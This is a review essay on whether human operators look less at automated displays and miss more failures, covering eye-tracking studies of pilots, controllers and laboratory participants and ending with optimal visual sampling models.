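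In the next experiment, reported in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019) told half of their 40 participants that they would have to repeat the session if they did badly, although nobody actually had to. The eye tracker produced usable data for 38 participants. In 2022, the same laboratory cited this experiment and Karpinsky's as showing that people looked less at the aided task when tracking was harder. However, participants rated their workload about the same in both conditions, averaging about 52 with hard tracking and 50 with easy tracking on a scale from 6 to 126. If they did look less at the aided task when tracking was harder, where they looked depended more on what the task required than on how strained they felt.

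The 2022 experiment has the most detailed figures. It added the fuel task, so participants had two tasks to do by hand. In the hard condition, the force pushing the target off course changed direction twice as fast as in the easy one. The 34 students whose data the researchers analysed spent the following shares of their time looking at each task:

| Task | Easy tracking | Hard tracking |
|---|---|---|
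| Tracking | 32% | 46% |
| Fuel management | 45% | 36% |
| System monitoring, with the warning light | 13% | 11% |

The drop in looking at the monitoring task is reliable but small. Sato and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 15, meaning that the data were about 15 times more likely under a statistical model with an effect of tracking difficulty than under one without it. The effect size was 0.04, which is not comparable with Onnasch and colleagues' figure because they used a different version of η².

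When tracking became harder, the share of time students spent looking at the manual fuel task fell by 9 percentage points, or a fifth of its earlier level. The share for the automated monitoring task fell by 2 points, or about 15% of its earlier level. Students took most of the extra time for tracking from the fuel task, which had a larger share to begin with. This makes it hard to argue that people look less at a display because it is automated. They seem to have looked less at everything except the task that had become harder. An extra group with hard and easy tracking but no warning light would show whether the light made any difference.

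The same experiment also varied how well students had to track. In *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, a master's thesis on which the paper draws, Sato (2020) suggested that harder tracking might reduce monitoring by leading people to treat tracking as more important. To test this, the researchers set each student a target for tracking error based on their practice session. Half had to do better than their own average, and the other half could do worse. Students with the demanding target spent 10% of their time looking at the monitoring task, against 14% for those with the lenient one, a larger gap than hard tracking produced. The fuel task again lost the most looking time, falling from 50% to 31%.

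So an instruction about goals shifted gaze at least as much as a change in the work itself. This affects comparisons between experiments, because participants who are told that all tasks are equal may still decide for themselves which one matters. A low share of gaze on an automated display may also reflect the operator's instructions.

### False alarms without misses

In both the 2019 and the 2022 experiments, all of the warning light's errors were false alarms. The researchers left out automation misses because Karpinsky and colleagues had found that performance and trust were similar whichever kind of error the light made. This was reasonable for a study of trust, but it meant that a student who ignored the gauges until the light turned red would have missed no failures. The gaze data therefore show where people look when a task becomes harder, but they can't be used to test for complacency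 by checking whether people who look less would catch a failure the light didn't signal.

The choice also affects what the looking consisted of. In the 2022 experiment, the light came on 40 times in each 20-minute block. A student who spent 13% of the block looking at the monitoring task looked at it for 156 seconds, or 3.9 seconds per alarm. At 11%, this falls to 3.3 seconds. Responding to a real alarm meant clicking on the red box, the green box and the faulty gauge, so dealing with alarms could account for most of this time. If so, students did little unprompted monitoring to begin with, and the small drop in looking when tracking was hard may partly reflect fewer or shorter looks per alarm. Students took an average of 3.3 seconds to make their first response to a real alarm when tracking was hard, compared with 2.8 seconds when it was easy. They also made more errors on these alarms (9%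 against 6%). Onnasch and colleagues' analysis separated looks that followed an alarm from looks that did not, which percent dwell time alone cannot do.

People also learn different things from false alarms and misses, so two systems that are both 70% reliable can give them quite different reasons to look. Someone whose aid only gives false alarms can learn that unprompted looks never find anything, while someone who happens to catch a few failures that the aid missed learns that they sometimes do.

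### Time spent with the system

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, which is short compared with a working shift. In the preprint *Automation to Autonomy*, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025) had 75 participants track a target and monitor gauges over three sessions, with the help of a 70%-reliable signalling system. The researchers described the system to some participants as automation and to others as autonomy (a system that acts without human input). Both groups looked at the monitoring task less over time. Trust based on the system's performance rose over the same period.

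If people look less at an automated display over repeated sessions, practice alone could explain the decline, rather than growing used to the automation. Someone in a third session probably reads a gauge and finds the right button faster than someone in a first, and so needs less looking time for the same amount of monitoring. People may also look less because they get tired or bored. Comparing them with a group that did the same sessions without a signalling system would separate the effect of the automation from the effect of practice.

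The alarm experiment did include such a group, and its students looked at the gauges more as time went on. So did those with the 68.75% alarm, which was almost exactly as reliable as the system in the preprint. Looking therefore rose in the alarm experiment, which lasted 30 minutes, but fell in the preprint's experiment, which lasted three sessions. People may watch an unreliable system more closely while they learn its faults and relax afterwards. The experiments also differed in the number of manual tasks, which could also explain the result. To choose between these explanations, a study would need to follow the same people from their first half-hour through several sessions with aids of different reliability, and nobody has done this yet.

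In a 2007 experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, people monitored aircraft displays over three sessions of about 100 minutes each. Their detection of automation failures neither improved nor worsened with experience. Onnasch and colleagues point out that the experiment measured monitoring through performance, so participants may have looked at the displays less in later sessions and still detected failures as well as before.

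Automation may also make people less engaged without changing where they look. Bernhardt (2020), in *The Effects Of Modulating Accommodative-Vergence Stress Within The Context Of Operator Performance*, had 95 people do a 40-minute MATB session with or without automation. Those with automation rated themselves as less engaged, had smaller pupils and showed brain activity associated with lower engagement. Automation and time on the task were the main influences on engagement. A less engaged person might look at the gauges as often as before but take in less.

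### How far the claim holds

The best evidence that people look less at more reliable automation comes from comparing people who each have a single alarm that sometimes misses failures. When reliability ranged from about 69% to 94%, people with more reliable alarms tended to spend less time looking at the gauges while no alarm was showing. This evidence comes mainly from one experiment with 13 people in each group, and its clearest statistical result concerns change over half an hour. The pattern did not hold across several displays watched by one person, at least in the simulation that Foroughi and colleagues used. The experiments with harder tracking don't support the claim either, because reliability never varied in them.

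As in the 1993 experiment, the automation was far less reliable than most real equipment. Yusuke Yamani, who took part in the Old Dominion experiments, says in a slide presentation, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, that the error rates of about 30% in earlier experiments were unrealistically high. Even the most reliable display in these gaze studies, at 95%, failed on one event in 20.

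Bailey and Scerbo tested automation that was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable, which is closer to the reliability of real equipment. As reliability rose, participants detected fewer failures and responded more slowly to those they did detect. This suggests that people may continue to look less at a display as its reliability rises well above the levels in the eye-tracking experiments. But this conclusion infers looking from missed failures, as researchers did in the 1990s. Testing it directly is slow, because at 99.7% reliability a participant has to handle more than 300 events, on average, for each failure.

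## Do those who look less miss more failures?

Bailey and Scerbo recorded missed failures but not gaze, and accident investigators usually lack gaze data too. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board listed inadequate monitoring or cross-checking in 31 of 37 major accidents involving flight crews. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, objects that investigators who write such findings have evidence of what the pilots missed but not of how they were monitoring.

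Jarvis tracked the gaze of 17 Boeing 737 crews in a simulator and found that pilots normally look much less at an important display when the autopilot is on. Over 375 seconds, the flying pilots looked at the attitude display, which shows pitch and bank, for an average of 213 seconds when flying by hand and 48 seconds with the autopilot on. The second pilot, whose job was to monitor, also looked at it less with the autopilot on (40 seconds instead of 59).

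These were routine flights with no failures to catch, so they can't show whether the pilots who looked least would have missed one. An investigator who found the same pattern before an accident would learn little from it, because most crews who land safely probably look that little too. To test whether people who look less miss more failures, researchers need gaze records from people who missed a failure and people who caught the same one.

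### Controllers and a conflict the aid missed

The best-known comparison of this kind is Metzger and Parasuraman's (2005) *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, which tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots and controllers would share decisions about routes. A computer aid warned the controllers when two aircraft were on course for a conflict. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable and improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid missed one conflict, and controllers detected that conflict better without the aid than with it.

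The eye movements suggested why. Controllers who missed the conflict had fixated the radar less with the aid than without it, while those who caught it showed no such decrease. The radar shows the aircraft themselves, so controllers could use it to find a conflict that the aid had missed.

The design has advantages over most laboratory studies of complacency because it used professional controllers and compared each controller's gaze with the aid to their own baseline without it. A controller who naturally makes few fixations would make few in both conditions and show no drop.

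The comparison is statistically weak, though, because a significant drop in one group and no significant drop in another do not establish that the groups differ. Suppose the aid reduced fixations on the radar by 10 percentage points among controllers who missed the conflict, with a standard error of 4, and by 5 points among those who caught it, with a standard error of 5. Only the first drop would be statistically significant. But the difference between the two drops would be 5 points with a standard error of about 6.4, so it could easily be due to chance. The risk of mistaking chance for a real difference is greatest when one group is small, and researchers cannot control the group sizes because they depend on how many participants miss the conflict. The argument requires a direct test of the difference between the drops.

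Even if the difference is real, controllers may scan the radar less for reasons other than complacency. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, tried to explain why aircraft over Sweden had come too close together in 2011 and 2012 although the controllers' conflict detection tool was working as designed. They suggest that controllers may have to choose between searching for conflicts themselves and examining the possible conflicts the tool presents. Controllers who had to make this choice would look less at the rest of the traffic because the tool had added to their work, not because it had made them complacent.

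### One miss in forty minutes

Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, used automation closer in reliability to real equipment. They asked 73 people to supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm.

Only 34% of the participants, about 25 people, correctly identified the miss. Twice as many (67%) identified the false alarm, which, unlike the miss, gave them something to check. In Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, about half the participants noticed the single failure, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

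Participants who detected the failures had longer dwell times on the centre feed than those who missed them, and moved their gaze to it significantly more often. This supports a link between looking and detecting, but only for one of the three feeds. Those participants may have looked less at the other two, so the result does not show that they watched the automation more overall.

People who caught the false alarm also moved their gaze between the displays in a less predictable order (a more complex scan pattern). Foroughi and colleagues report this difference for the false alarm but not for the miss, the failure that matters most for complacency.

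The scan pattern measurement covered the two minutes centred on the failure, so half of it came after the failure had begun. Somebody who notices a false alarm will probably look around to confirm that it is false, which would make their scan more complex. The complex scanning may therefore have resulted from noticing the failure. To find out whether gaze predicts detection, researchers have to use only the gaze from before the failure.

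Detection may also have changed how people looked for the rest of the session. Participants' trust in the system fell if they detected the failures and rose if they did not. Someone who missed the first failure had still seen no errors, while someone who caught it knew that the automation could fail. If trust affects looking, an average over the whole session would mix the looking that led to detection with the looking that resulted from it.

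### Three routes to a miss

Both experiments divide people into those who caught a failure and those who missed it. Gaze records also make it possible to divide the misses, because a person can miss a failure in at least three ways:

- They did not look at the display while the failure was visible.
- They looked too late to respond in time.
- They looked in time but did not notice the failure.

Looking more often would deal with the first of these and usually help with the second. It might do nothing for the third.

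The simulated drone flights described earlier show how much the timing of a look can matter. Wickens and colleagues divided 39 student pilots into four groups. Each pilot flew to a series of targets, searched the ground through a camera and watched gauges for ten system failures, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had 60%-reliable alarms that made four errors each. One of these alarms gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three.

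| Alarm | Percent dwell time on the gauges in quiet periods | Failures detected when busy | Average time to first look when busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 92% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 100% | 4.5 seconds |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 42% | 16 seconds |
| Mostly misses | 18.6% | 58% | 4.0 seconds |

The time to first look starts at the alarm, or at the failure for the group with no alarm. "Busy" means the pilot was inspecting a target with the camera when the failure occurred.

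The group that looked at the gauges least detected every failure because it had a perfect alarm. The group that looked most detected far fewer failures when busy than the group with no alarm. Across these four groups, then, less looking did not go with more misses. The groups had different alarms, so this doesn't rule out a link among individuals. But looking time alone isn't enough to judge a person's risk of missing a failure, because that risk also depends on which failures the alarm catches.

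The pilots with mostly false alarms show the second route most clearly. In quiet periods they looked at the gauges about as much as pilots with no alarm. But when an alarm sounded while they were busy, they took 16 seconds on average to look, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with a perfect alarm. Wickens and colleagues estimate that the pilots then spent another 7.5 seconds checking the gauges to make sure the alarm was true. That left little of the 30 seconds, and these pilots detected only 42% of the failures. They seem to have learned to put off responding to an alarm that was often wrong.

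The pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures looked within 4 seconds when it sounded, so the failures they missed were probably ones the alarm had also missed. Their high percent dwell time came from quiet periods, but they missed failures only when they were busy. In the quiet periods, all four groups detected every failure. Thirty seconds was evidently long enough for pilots with nothing else urgent to do, whether they spent 11% or 19% of their time on the gauges. The camera may have kept the miss-prone group from looking at the gauges when it would have helped, but this could not be seen from the dwell times.

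Some of these figures may be unreliable. The percent dwell times for the four parts of the display add up to between 104% and 111% in each group, which is impossible if they are shares of the same total, so the differences between groups are more trustworthy than the exact levels. When busy, the group with no alarm also took an average of 19 seconds to look at a failure but only 11.5 seconds to respond to it. Either these pilots noticed some failures in their peripheral vision or the two averages cover different failures. If the averages cover different failures, the estimate of 7.5 seconds for checking the gauges is also doubtful, because Wickens and colleagues calculated it by subtracting one kind of average from the other. The reported statistics also imply that the main analyses included only about 30 pilots, or seven or eight in each group.

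### Pilots who looked and did nothing

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) found many examples of the third route in a study of airline pilots. Pilots control a modern airliner largely by selecting modes for its automation. The flight mode annunciator, a small strip on the main flight display, shows which modes are active and may be the only warning that the aircraft is in the wrong one.

In *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines, ten captains and ten first officers, each flew a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers changed the runway, altitude limits and clearances during the flight, and several times they put a false mode on the display to see whether the pilot would notice. They recorded eye movements throughout and tested the pilots' knowledge of the automation afterwards.

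In one event, the aircraft was cruising in a mode that would hold its altitude instead of beginning the planned descent. Mumaw and Billman report that four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the correct mode before the descent was due. Of the 16 who did not, nine had fixated the name of the wrong mode but taken no action. An analyst with only the performance data might have attributed all 16 failures to not looking.

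Assuming that the four successful pilots also looked at the mode, 13 of the 20 pilots looked and four of them acted, while none of the seven who didn't look acted. This is what we would expect if looking were necessary but not enough. With only 20 pilots, though, it is weak evidence that looking is necessary. If looking had no effect, there would still be about a 15% chance that all four pilots who acted were among the 13 who looked.

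Many of the pilots whose aircraft did not descend were surprised and did not understand why. Some may not have registered which mode was showing, and others may have read it correctly without knowing what it would do. Eye movements cannot distinguish these two explanations, which is presumably why the researchers also tested the pilots' knowledge. The event also differs from an automation miss in the MATB, where the person only has to recognize an abnormal reading. These pilots had to work out that a legitimate mode, on a display that looked normal, was wrong for that moment.

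A later NASA experiment used an actual failure. In *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data During Conditions Conducive to Loss of Airplane State*, Dill, Young and colleagues tested 11 two-pilot airline crews in a simulator resembling a Boeing 787. One scenario was based on a 2009 Turkish Airlines accident. At about 1,600 feet on the approach, the instrument that measures height above the ground failed, and the automation responded by changing modes and holding the engines at idle. The only signs were the height reading, shown in small figures, and the new modes on the flight mode annunciator. None of the pilots had encountered this failure before.

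In eight of the 11 flights, the pilot flying looked at the annunciator within 5 seconds of the failure. The monitoring pilots were slower, and in five flights they took more than 18 seconds to look at it. Every crew eventually disconnected the automation, but several took 30 to 60 seconds. Some crews asked each other what had just happened and never mentioned the mode change, although the recordings showed them looking at or near where it was displayed.

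Dill and colleagues compare two flights to suggest that the monitoring pilot's looks made a difference. In one flight, the monitoring pilot looked at the annunciator after 2 seconds and kept looking for 11, and the flying pilot kept the aircraft's pitch fairly steady. In the other, the monitoring pilot took 35 seconds to look, the flying pilot's brief glance led to no comment, and the pitch varied widely. The researchers picked these two cases out of 11 after seeing the results, so the cases illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

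It is also hard to show that somebody looked without noticing. The annunciator is a narrow strip at the top of the main flight display, and the pilots had good reason to look at the attitude display just below it. A small error in the gaze recording could cause a look at the attitude display to be recorded as a look at the annunciator. Some pilots who seemed to look at the annunciator without noticing may therefore not have looked at it. The same problem could affect the 747 study, where the mode display was equally small.

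### Gauges that people could not avoid

In the studies described so far, people chose where to look. Duley and colleagues (1997) removed most of that choice by superimposing the automated gauges on the tracking task. Participants had to watch the target to control it, so they were also looking at or very near the gauges. Detection was still worse when the monitoring was automated than when people did it by hand.

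Putting the gauges where everyone was already looking did not remove the effect, so looking away from the automated display cannot be the only reason people miss failures. Automation must also have changed what people did with the information in front of them.

They may have given the gauges less thought. Someone who expects the automation to find abnormal readings has less reason to compare each gauge with its normal range, and can treat the gauges as background while concentrating on the target. Mumaw and Billman describe an experiment in which people followed one part of the action in a video, and almost half failed to notice an unexpected event in the same place, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through. The two think something similar happened before the Spanair 5022 accident, when a visual check failed to reveal that the flaps were not set correctly for take-off.

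Participants' minds may also have wandered more under automation. Mumaw and Billman cite Casner and Schooler's finding that pilots may keep their minds from wandering when they expect a short, important period of monitoring. A person who believes the automation is handling the gauges may not consider any particular minute important.

The result does not rule out looking away as another cause of missed failures, because superimposing the displays removes that cause. In the ordinary MATB, the gauges are in a different part of the screen from the target, and in a cockpit they may be even further away. People who use these layouts can miss a failure both because they look at the gauges less and because they take in less when they do look.

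Participants also may not have looked directly at every gauge. Someone tracking a target could have kept their gaze a degree or two from a gauge without reading it, because peripheral vision is poor for fine detail. Missed failures could then be partly due to small differences in where people looked within the combined display. An eye tracker accurate enough to distinguish looks at the target from looks at each gauge could test this, but when the objects overlap, even a small error would assign a look to the wrong one.

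### Sorting people by outcome

Metzger and Parasuraman, and Foroughi and colleagues, grouped participants by whether they missed the failure, then compared how the two groups had looked at the display. When each person faces only one automation miss, chance strongly affects who ends up in which group, so both groups mix people who tend to look often with people who tend to look rarely.

Suppose half of the participants spend 20% of their time on a display and have a 70% chance of catching a failure, and the other half spend 10% and have a 30% chance. Those who catch the failure will average 17% of their time on the display, because 70% of them are frequent lookers, and those who miss it will average 13%. The gap between these groups is only 4 percentage points, although frequent and infrequent lookers differ by 10, and with a dozen people in each group the researchers could easily fail to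 detect it. Giving each person three failures and sorting them by whether they caught at least two would widen the gap only to about 5.7 points. It would also make the automation less like the reliable systems that airlines buy.

A null result from such a comparison is therefore weak evidence against a link. When the groups are small, a statistically significant difference will tend to exaggerate the true one, because only an unusually large difference reaches significance.

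Luck can also make gaze differ between people with identical habits. If everyone checks a gauge equally often, and whoever happens to look during a failure catches it, those who caught it will by definition have looked more around the time of the failure. This confirms that people need to look at the right time, but it does not show that those who missed the failure had been monitoring less. To test that, researchers need gaze data from well before the failure, as in a comparison of each person's looking with and without an aid.

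A third factor, most obviously workload, may also cause both the reduced looking and the missed failure. A busy person has less time to check a display and less attention for what it shows, so they might miss a failure even if something made them look. Dill and colleagues relied on this in another scenario, in which the automatic speed control switched off while the crew were dealing with a runway change. Tiredness, low motivation and lack of skill could also reduce both looking and detection. Metzger and Parasuraman used each controller as their own baseline, which removes stable differences between people, but not differences in how hard they found the task on the day or how they chose to use the aid.

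Experiments that randomly assign people to look more or less would avoid the problem. Duley and colleagues came close by using the layout to control where people looked, and they found that automation still impaired detection. No study described here kept the automation and workload the same while making some people look at the display more often than they would have chosen to. The evidence supports the view that people who never look at a failed display will usually miss the failure, and it gives some reason to think that people who cut back on looking miss more. It does not yet show how many failures a person would catch by looking, for example, twice as often.

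Airlines face the same gap when they train pilots. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, reviewed the research for the FAA and spoke with 12 aviation professionals. She concluded that there is wide agreement that pilots should monitor better, but researchers still know too little about what effective scanning looks like. Most official guidance describes the result pilots should achieve without explaining how to scan to achieve it.

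## How often should an operator look?

The working definition of complacency requires a standard for how often people should look. The comparisons described so far can show who looked less, but they can't establish whether that was too little. A normative sampling rate would provide this standard. It is the optimal rate of looking under a stated model, given how often failures happen, how serious their consequences are and what else the person has to do.

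Researchers have built models of this kind since the 1960s, mostly with pilots in mind. Some assume that the operator wants to follow a reading as it changes, and others assume the goal is to catch a failure as efficiently as possible. This assumption can greatly change the recommended sampling rate.

### Looking often enough to follow a signal

The psychologist John Senders started from the sampling theorem, a result in communication engineering. A fluctuating signal is a sum of waves, and its bandwidth *W* is the frequency of the fastest one, in cycles per second (Hz). According to the theorem, 2*W* evenly spaced readings per second are enough to reconstruct the whole signal. A gauge with a bandwidth of 0.1 Hz therefore needs 0.2 looks per second, or one every 5 seconds. With fewer looks, the pointer could swing away and back without the observer knowing.

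An operator who can also see how fast the pointer is moving learns more from each look. Under an extension of the theorem, that operator needs only half as many looks, or *W* per second, which is one every 10 seconds for the same gauge.

*An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) also estimates how long each look should last. Its formula for the share of an observer's time that an instrument takes up is 2*W* × (*K* log₂(*A*/*E*) + *C*). *W* is the signal's bandwidth, *A* is the typical size of its swings, *E* is the error the observer can tolerate, *K* is the time needed to take in one bit of information, and *C* is the fixed time needed to move and settle the eyes. Adding up the shares shows whether one person can watch a whole panel. For example, if each look takes 1 second, five gauges with a bandwidth of 0.1 Hz would take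 up all of the observer's time.

Senders tested the rule in experiments that *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes in detail. In the first, published in 1964, five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Their looking rate rose almost linearly with bandwidth (*W*), at 0.05 + 2.44*W* looks per second. In later experiments, five high school students with at least 10 hours of training watched six dials. Their looking rate also rose almost perfectly linearly, but much less steeply, at 0.18 + 0.61*W*.

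| Dial | Looks per second under the 2*W* rule | Looks per second on Senders's fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest of four (0.08 Hz) | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Fastest of four (0.64 Hz) | 1.28 | 1.61 |
| Slowest of six (0.03 Hz) | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Fastest of six (0.48 Hz) | 0.96 | 0.47 |

With six dials, the students looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as the rule requires and at the fastest about half as often. The bandwidths in both sets add up to 1.2 Hz, which requires 2.4 looks per second, so the extra dials didn't increase the total demand. Senders thought the students tended to forget the readings of the very slow dials. Checking those dials again would have left less time for the fast ones.

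### Why the rule fitted

The theorem is about reconstructing signals, but the students only had to notice when a pointer crossed a limit. Senders and colleagues pointed this out themselves and explained why the first results had fitted the theorem anyway. All the signals had swings of the same size, and the limits were equally far from the average on every dial, so the students had to look at each dial at a rate proportional to its bandwidth. If one dial had had a tighter limit, this proportion would not have held. Baron and Kleinman (1968), in *The Human as an Optimal Controller and Information Processor*, called the agreement "somewhat fortuitous" for this reason.

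An observer who only needs to know whether a pointer has passed a limit can use each reading to decide when to look again. If the pointer is far from the limit, the next look can wait, but if it is close, the observer should look again soon. This is called conditional sampling. Jerome Elkind, one of Senders's co-authors, worked out a version in which the observer looks again once the chance that the pointer is over the limit rises to some acceptable level.

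Suppose a pointer drifts at random around its average, readings taken a minute apart have a correlation of 0.37, and the limit is two standard deviations above the average. If the observer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that the pointer will be over the limit at the next look, Elkind's formula gives an interval of 16 seconds when the pointer is at its average and just under 4 seconds when it is halfway to the limit. If the observer accepts a 1 in 100 chance, the intervals are 40 and 8 seconds. The best interval therefore depends on how much risk is acceptable, which cannot be determined from the signal.

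### The Delft replication

Senders could not check whether people sample conditionally, because he had no synchronized record of pointer and eye movements. Eisma and colleagues at Delft University of Technology repeated the six-dial experiment with such a record. They showed 86 students seven 90-second videos of six pointers moving at the same bandwidths Senders had used, and asked them to press the spacebar whenever a pointer crossed its limit.

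On average, the students looked at the dials at nearly the same rates as Senders's five participants. In each video, the slope of the line was between 0.61 and 0.68. But the new recordings also showed that where students looked depended on the pointers' position and speed at the time. Students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45° away. They also looked more at pointers that were moving fast, whether towards the limit or away from it. When the pointer of a slow dial briefly moved fast, students looked at that dial about as much as at a fast one.

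The students had practised on a single dial for only 20 seconds, yet they looked more at the faster dials within the first 15 seconds of a video. Eisma and colleagues conclude that people do not need to learn a dial's bandwidth before they do this, and probably notice movement in their peripheral vision. The researchers did not block peripheral vision to test this. If they are right, people may be slow to look at a failure that involves no movement, such as the frozen radar screens at Miami in 1976.

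The slope also depended on the layout. It was 1.00 with the fast dials in the middle of the display and 0.44 in the layout that required the most eye movement. The students looked less at fast dials that were harder to reach, although these were just as likely to cross their limits.

These looking rates are a poor guide to how often people should look, because the students responded within half a second to only about half of the crossings. They did worst on the slowest dial, where they caught 31%, even though the fitted line suggests they looked at it about every 5 seconds and the 2*W* rule requires only one look every 17 seconds. Readings taken at the 2*W* rate are enough to reconstruct the signal afterwards, using later readings as well as earlier ones, but an operator who has to respond to a crossing as it happens cannot wait for the later readings.

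A more basic limitation of the rule as a standard for monitoring automation is that it ignores how often the automation fails and how much a failure matters. It depends only on bandwidth, which describes how fast a reading changes, so it gives the same rate for two gauges with the same bandwidth even if one fails every hour and the other every ten years.

### Adding costs

Senders and colleagues suggested in 1966 that an observer's threshold for looking should depend on the penalties for looking and for a reading outside its limits. That year, Jaime Carbonell published a model that treats instruments as a queue for the operator's attention. According to Eisma and colleagues, he defined the risk of ignoring an instrument as the probability that it will exceed its limit, which grows with time since the last look, combined with the penalty if it does. The best strategy is to look next at the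 instrument with the highest risk. A slowly changing gauge can therefore take priority over a fast-changing one if exceeding its limit would have much worse consequences. Carbonell and colleagues tested the model in an experiment in 1968, but it has received little attention since.

Baron and Kleinman objected that earlier models treated the person purely as a monitor, although a pilot's control actions affect what the instruments will show. They modeled the choice of when to look as part of the pilot's larger problem of keeping errors and control movements, taken together, as small as possible despite delayed and imprecise perception.

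Baron and Kleinman assumed that a well-trained, motivated operator comes close to the best strategy, and used the model to predict what people would do. The assumption is useful for prediction, but it makes the model unsuitable for judging whether people look often enough. The same caution applies to *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025). In that model, the value that a simulated driver expects from the driving task falls while its eyes are off the road and recovers when it looks back. The researchers chose the model's settings to match experimental data. If researchers infer a model's penalties from the way people look, the model will tend to make that looking appear sensible. To judge the looking, they need to establish the penalties independently.

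### The SEEV model

The best-known recent account of where people look is the SEEV model, which Wickens and other colleagues introduced in 2003. It bases the probability of looking at an area on four things:

- **Salience** is how much the area stands out from its surroundings.
- **Effort** is how far the eyes or head must move to reach it. Greater effort discourages looking.
- **Expectancy** is how often the person expects something to happen there.
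- **Value** is how much it matters to notice what happens there.

Researchers can use expectancy and value to prescribe where an operator should look, because someone who wants to avoid serious misses should look where important events are frequent. The prescription has to use the true event rates and how serious each miss would actually be. A model that uses the operator's own beliefs about these describes where the operator will probably look, which may be the wrong place if the beliefs are wrong.

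Salience is descriptive, because a flashing light attracts the eye whether or not it signals anything important. Effort is mostly descriptive too, since a distant gauge is no less likely to fail than a near one. But moving the eyes takes time that the operator could spend on something else, so a prescriptive model can reasonably account for that time. Even with accurate inputs, the model predicts how people divide their looks between areas, but does not show whether they should check a gauge every 5 seconds or every 50.

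The four influences are also hard to separate. Eisma and colleagues note that faster dials are more salient, and people may assume these dials are more important. The same problem affects early studies of real cockpits. Fitts and colleagues recorded 40 pilots as they landed and took the frequency of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, later suggested that the pilots may have looked at some instruments more because their pointers moved faster. Nobody can check this, because Fitts and colleagues did not record the instruments' readings.

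Eisma (2021), in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*, found the model useful for interpreting his experiments but recommended adding people's perceptual shortcuts to it. For instance, people judging whether two objects would collide in a task that resembled air traffic control seemed to use rules of thumb, such as assuming that the closer object would arrive first.

### When every second of delay costs something

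Two simplified cases, which are illustrations rather than study findings, show how failure rates and costs can determine how often an operator should look. In both, failures happen at random, and all of them are automation misses. The operator looks at regular intervals, and each look is instant and always reveals any failure present. A look still has a cost, *c*, because it interrupts other work.

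In the first case, the harm grows steadily until the operator notices the failure, as when a tank leaks. Failures happen at a rate of *r* per second, and each second of delay costs *k*. If the operator looks every *T* seconds, a failure waits *T*/2 seconds on average before the next look. The total cost per second is:

*c*/*T* + *rkT*/2

The first term is the cost of looking, which falls as the interval gets longer, and the second is the cost of delay, which rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives a best interval of:

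*T* = √(2*c*/(*rk*))

Suppose a look is as undesirable as one second of delay, so that *c*/*k* is 1 second. The best interval between looks is about 35 seconds if there is one failure every 10 minutes, and about 268 seconds if there is one every 10 hours. Failures are 60 times less frequent in the second case, but the operator should look only about 8 times less often (the square root of 60).

People are therefore right to look less often at more reliable automation in this case, but the reduction should be much smaller than the improvement in reliability. Someone who looked 60 times less often would be looking far too rarely.

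Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total cost by only 25%, and multiplying or dividing it by four slightly more than doubles the cost. Moderate errors in the interval therefore matter little, which helps because nobody is likely to know *c* and *k* exactly. A small difference between an operator's rate and the best rate is also weak evidence of a serious lapse.

### When there is a deadline

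In the second case, the operator has to notice a failure within *D* seconds. Any delay up to *D* carries no penalty, and a longer one carries a penalty of *M*. The MATB gauges work roughly like this, since an abnormal reading disappears after 10 seconds.

An operator who looks every *D* seconds catches every failure, so looking more often would be a waste. If the interval *T* is longer than *D*, a look catches only the failures that began in the *D* seconds before it, so the operator misses a share of 1 − *D*/*T*. The total cost per second is then:

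*c*/*T* + *rM*(1 − *D*/*T*) = *rM* + (*c* − *rMD*)/*T*

The term *rMD* is the average loss that one look prevents. If it is greater than *c*, each look prevents more loss than it causes, so the operator should look every *D* seconds. If it is smaller, the operator should never look. An intermediate rate is never better, because each additional look prevents the same average loss as the last.

Suppose the deadline is 10 seconds and a missed failure is as bad as 1,000 looks. The switch then comes at one failure every 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. The table below compares the two cases.

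| Average time between failures | Best interval when delay costs something | Best interval with a 10-second deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 86 seconds (7 in 10 minutes) | 13 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 5 minutes (2 in 10 minutes) | 24 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 35 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 2.8 hours | 141 seconds | Looking and not looking cost the same |
| 10 hours | 268 seconds | Never look |

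The rule "never look" follows from the chosen values and would be dangerous if a failure could kill people. If *M* were a million looks instead of 1,000, the switch between looking and never looking would come at about one failure every 2,800 hours. A designer who concludes that no look is worthwhile should also ask whether a human monitor is the right safeguard.

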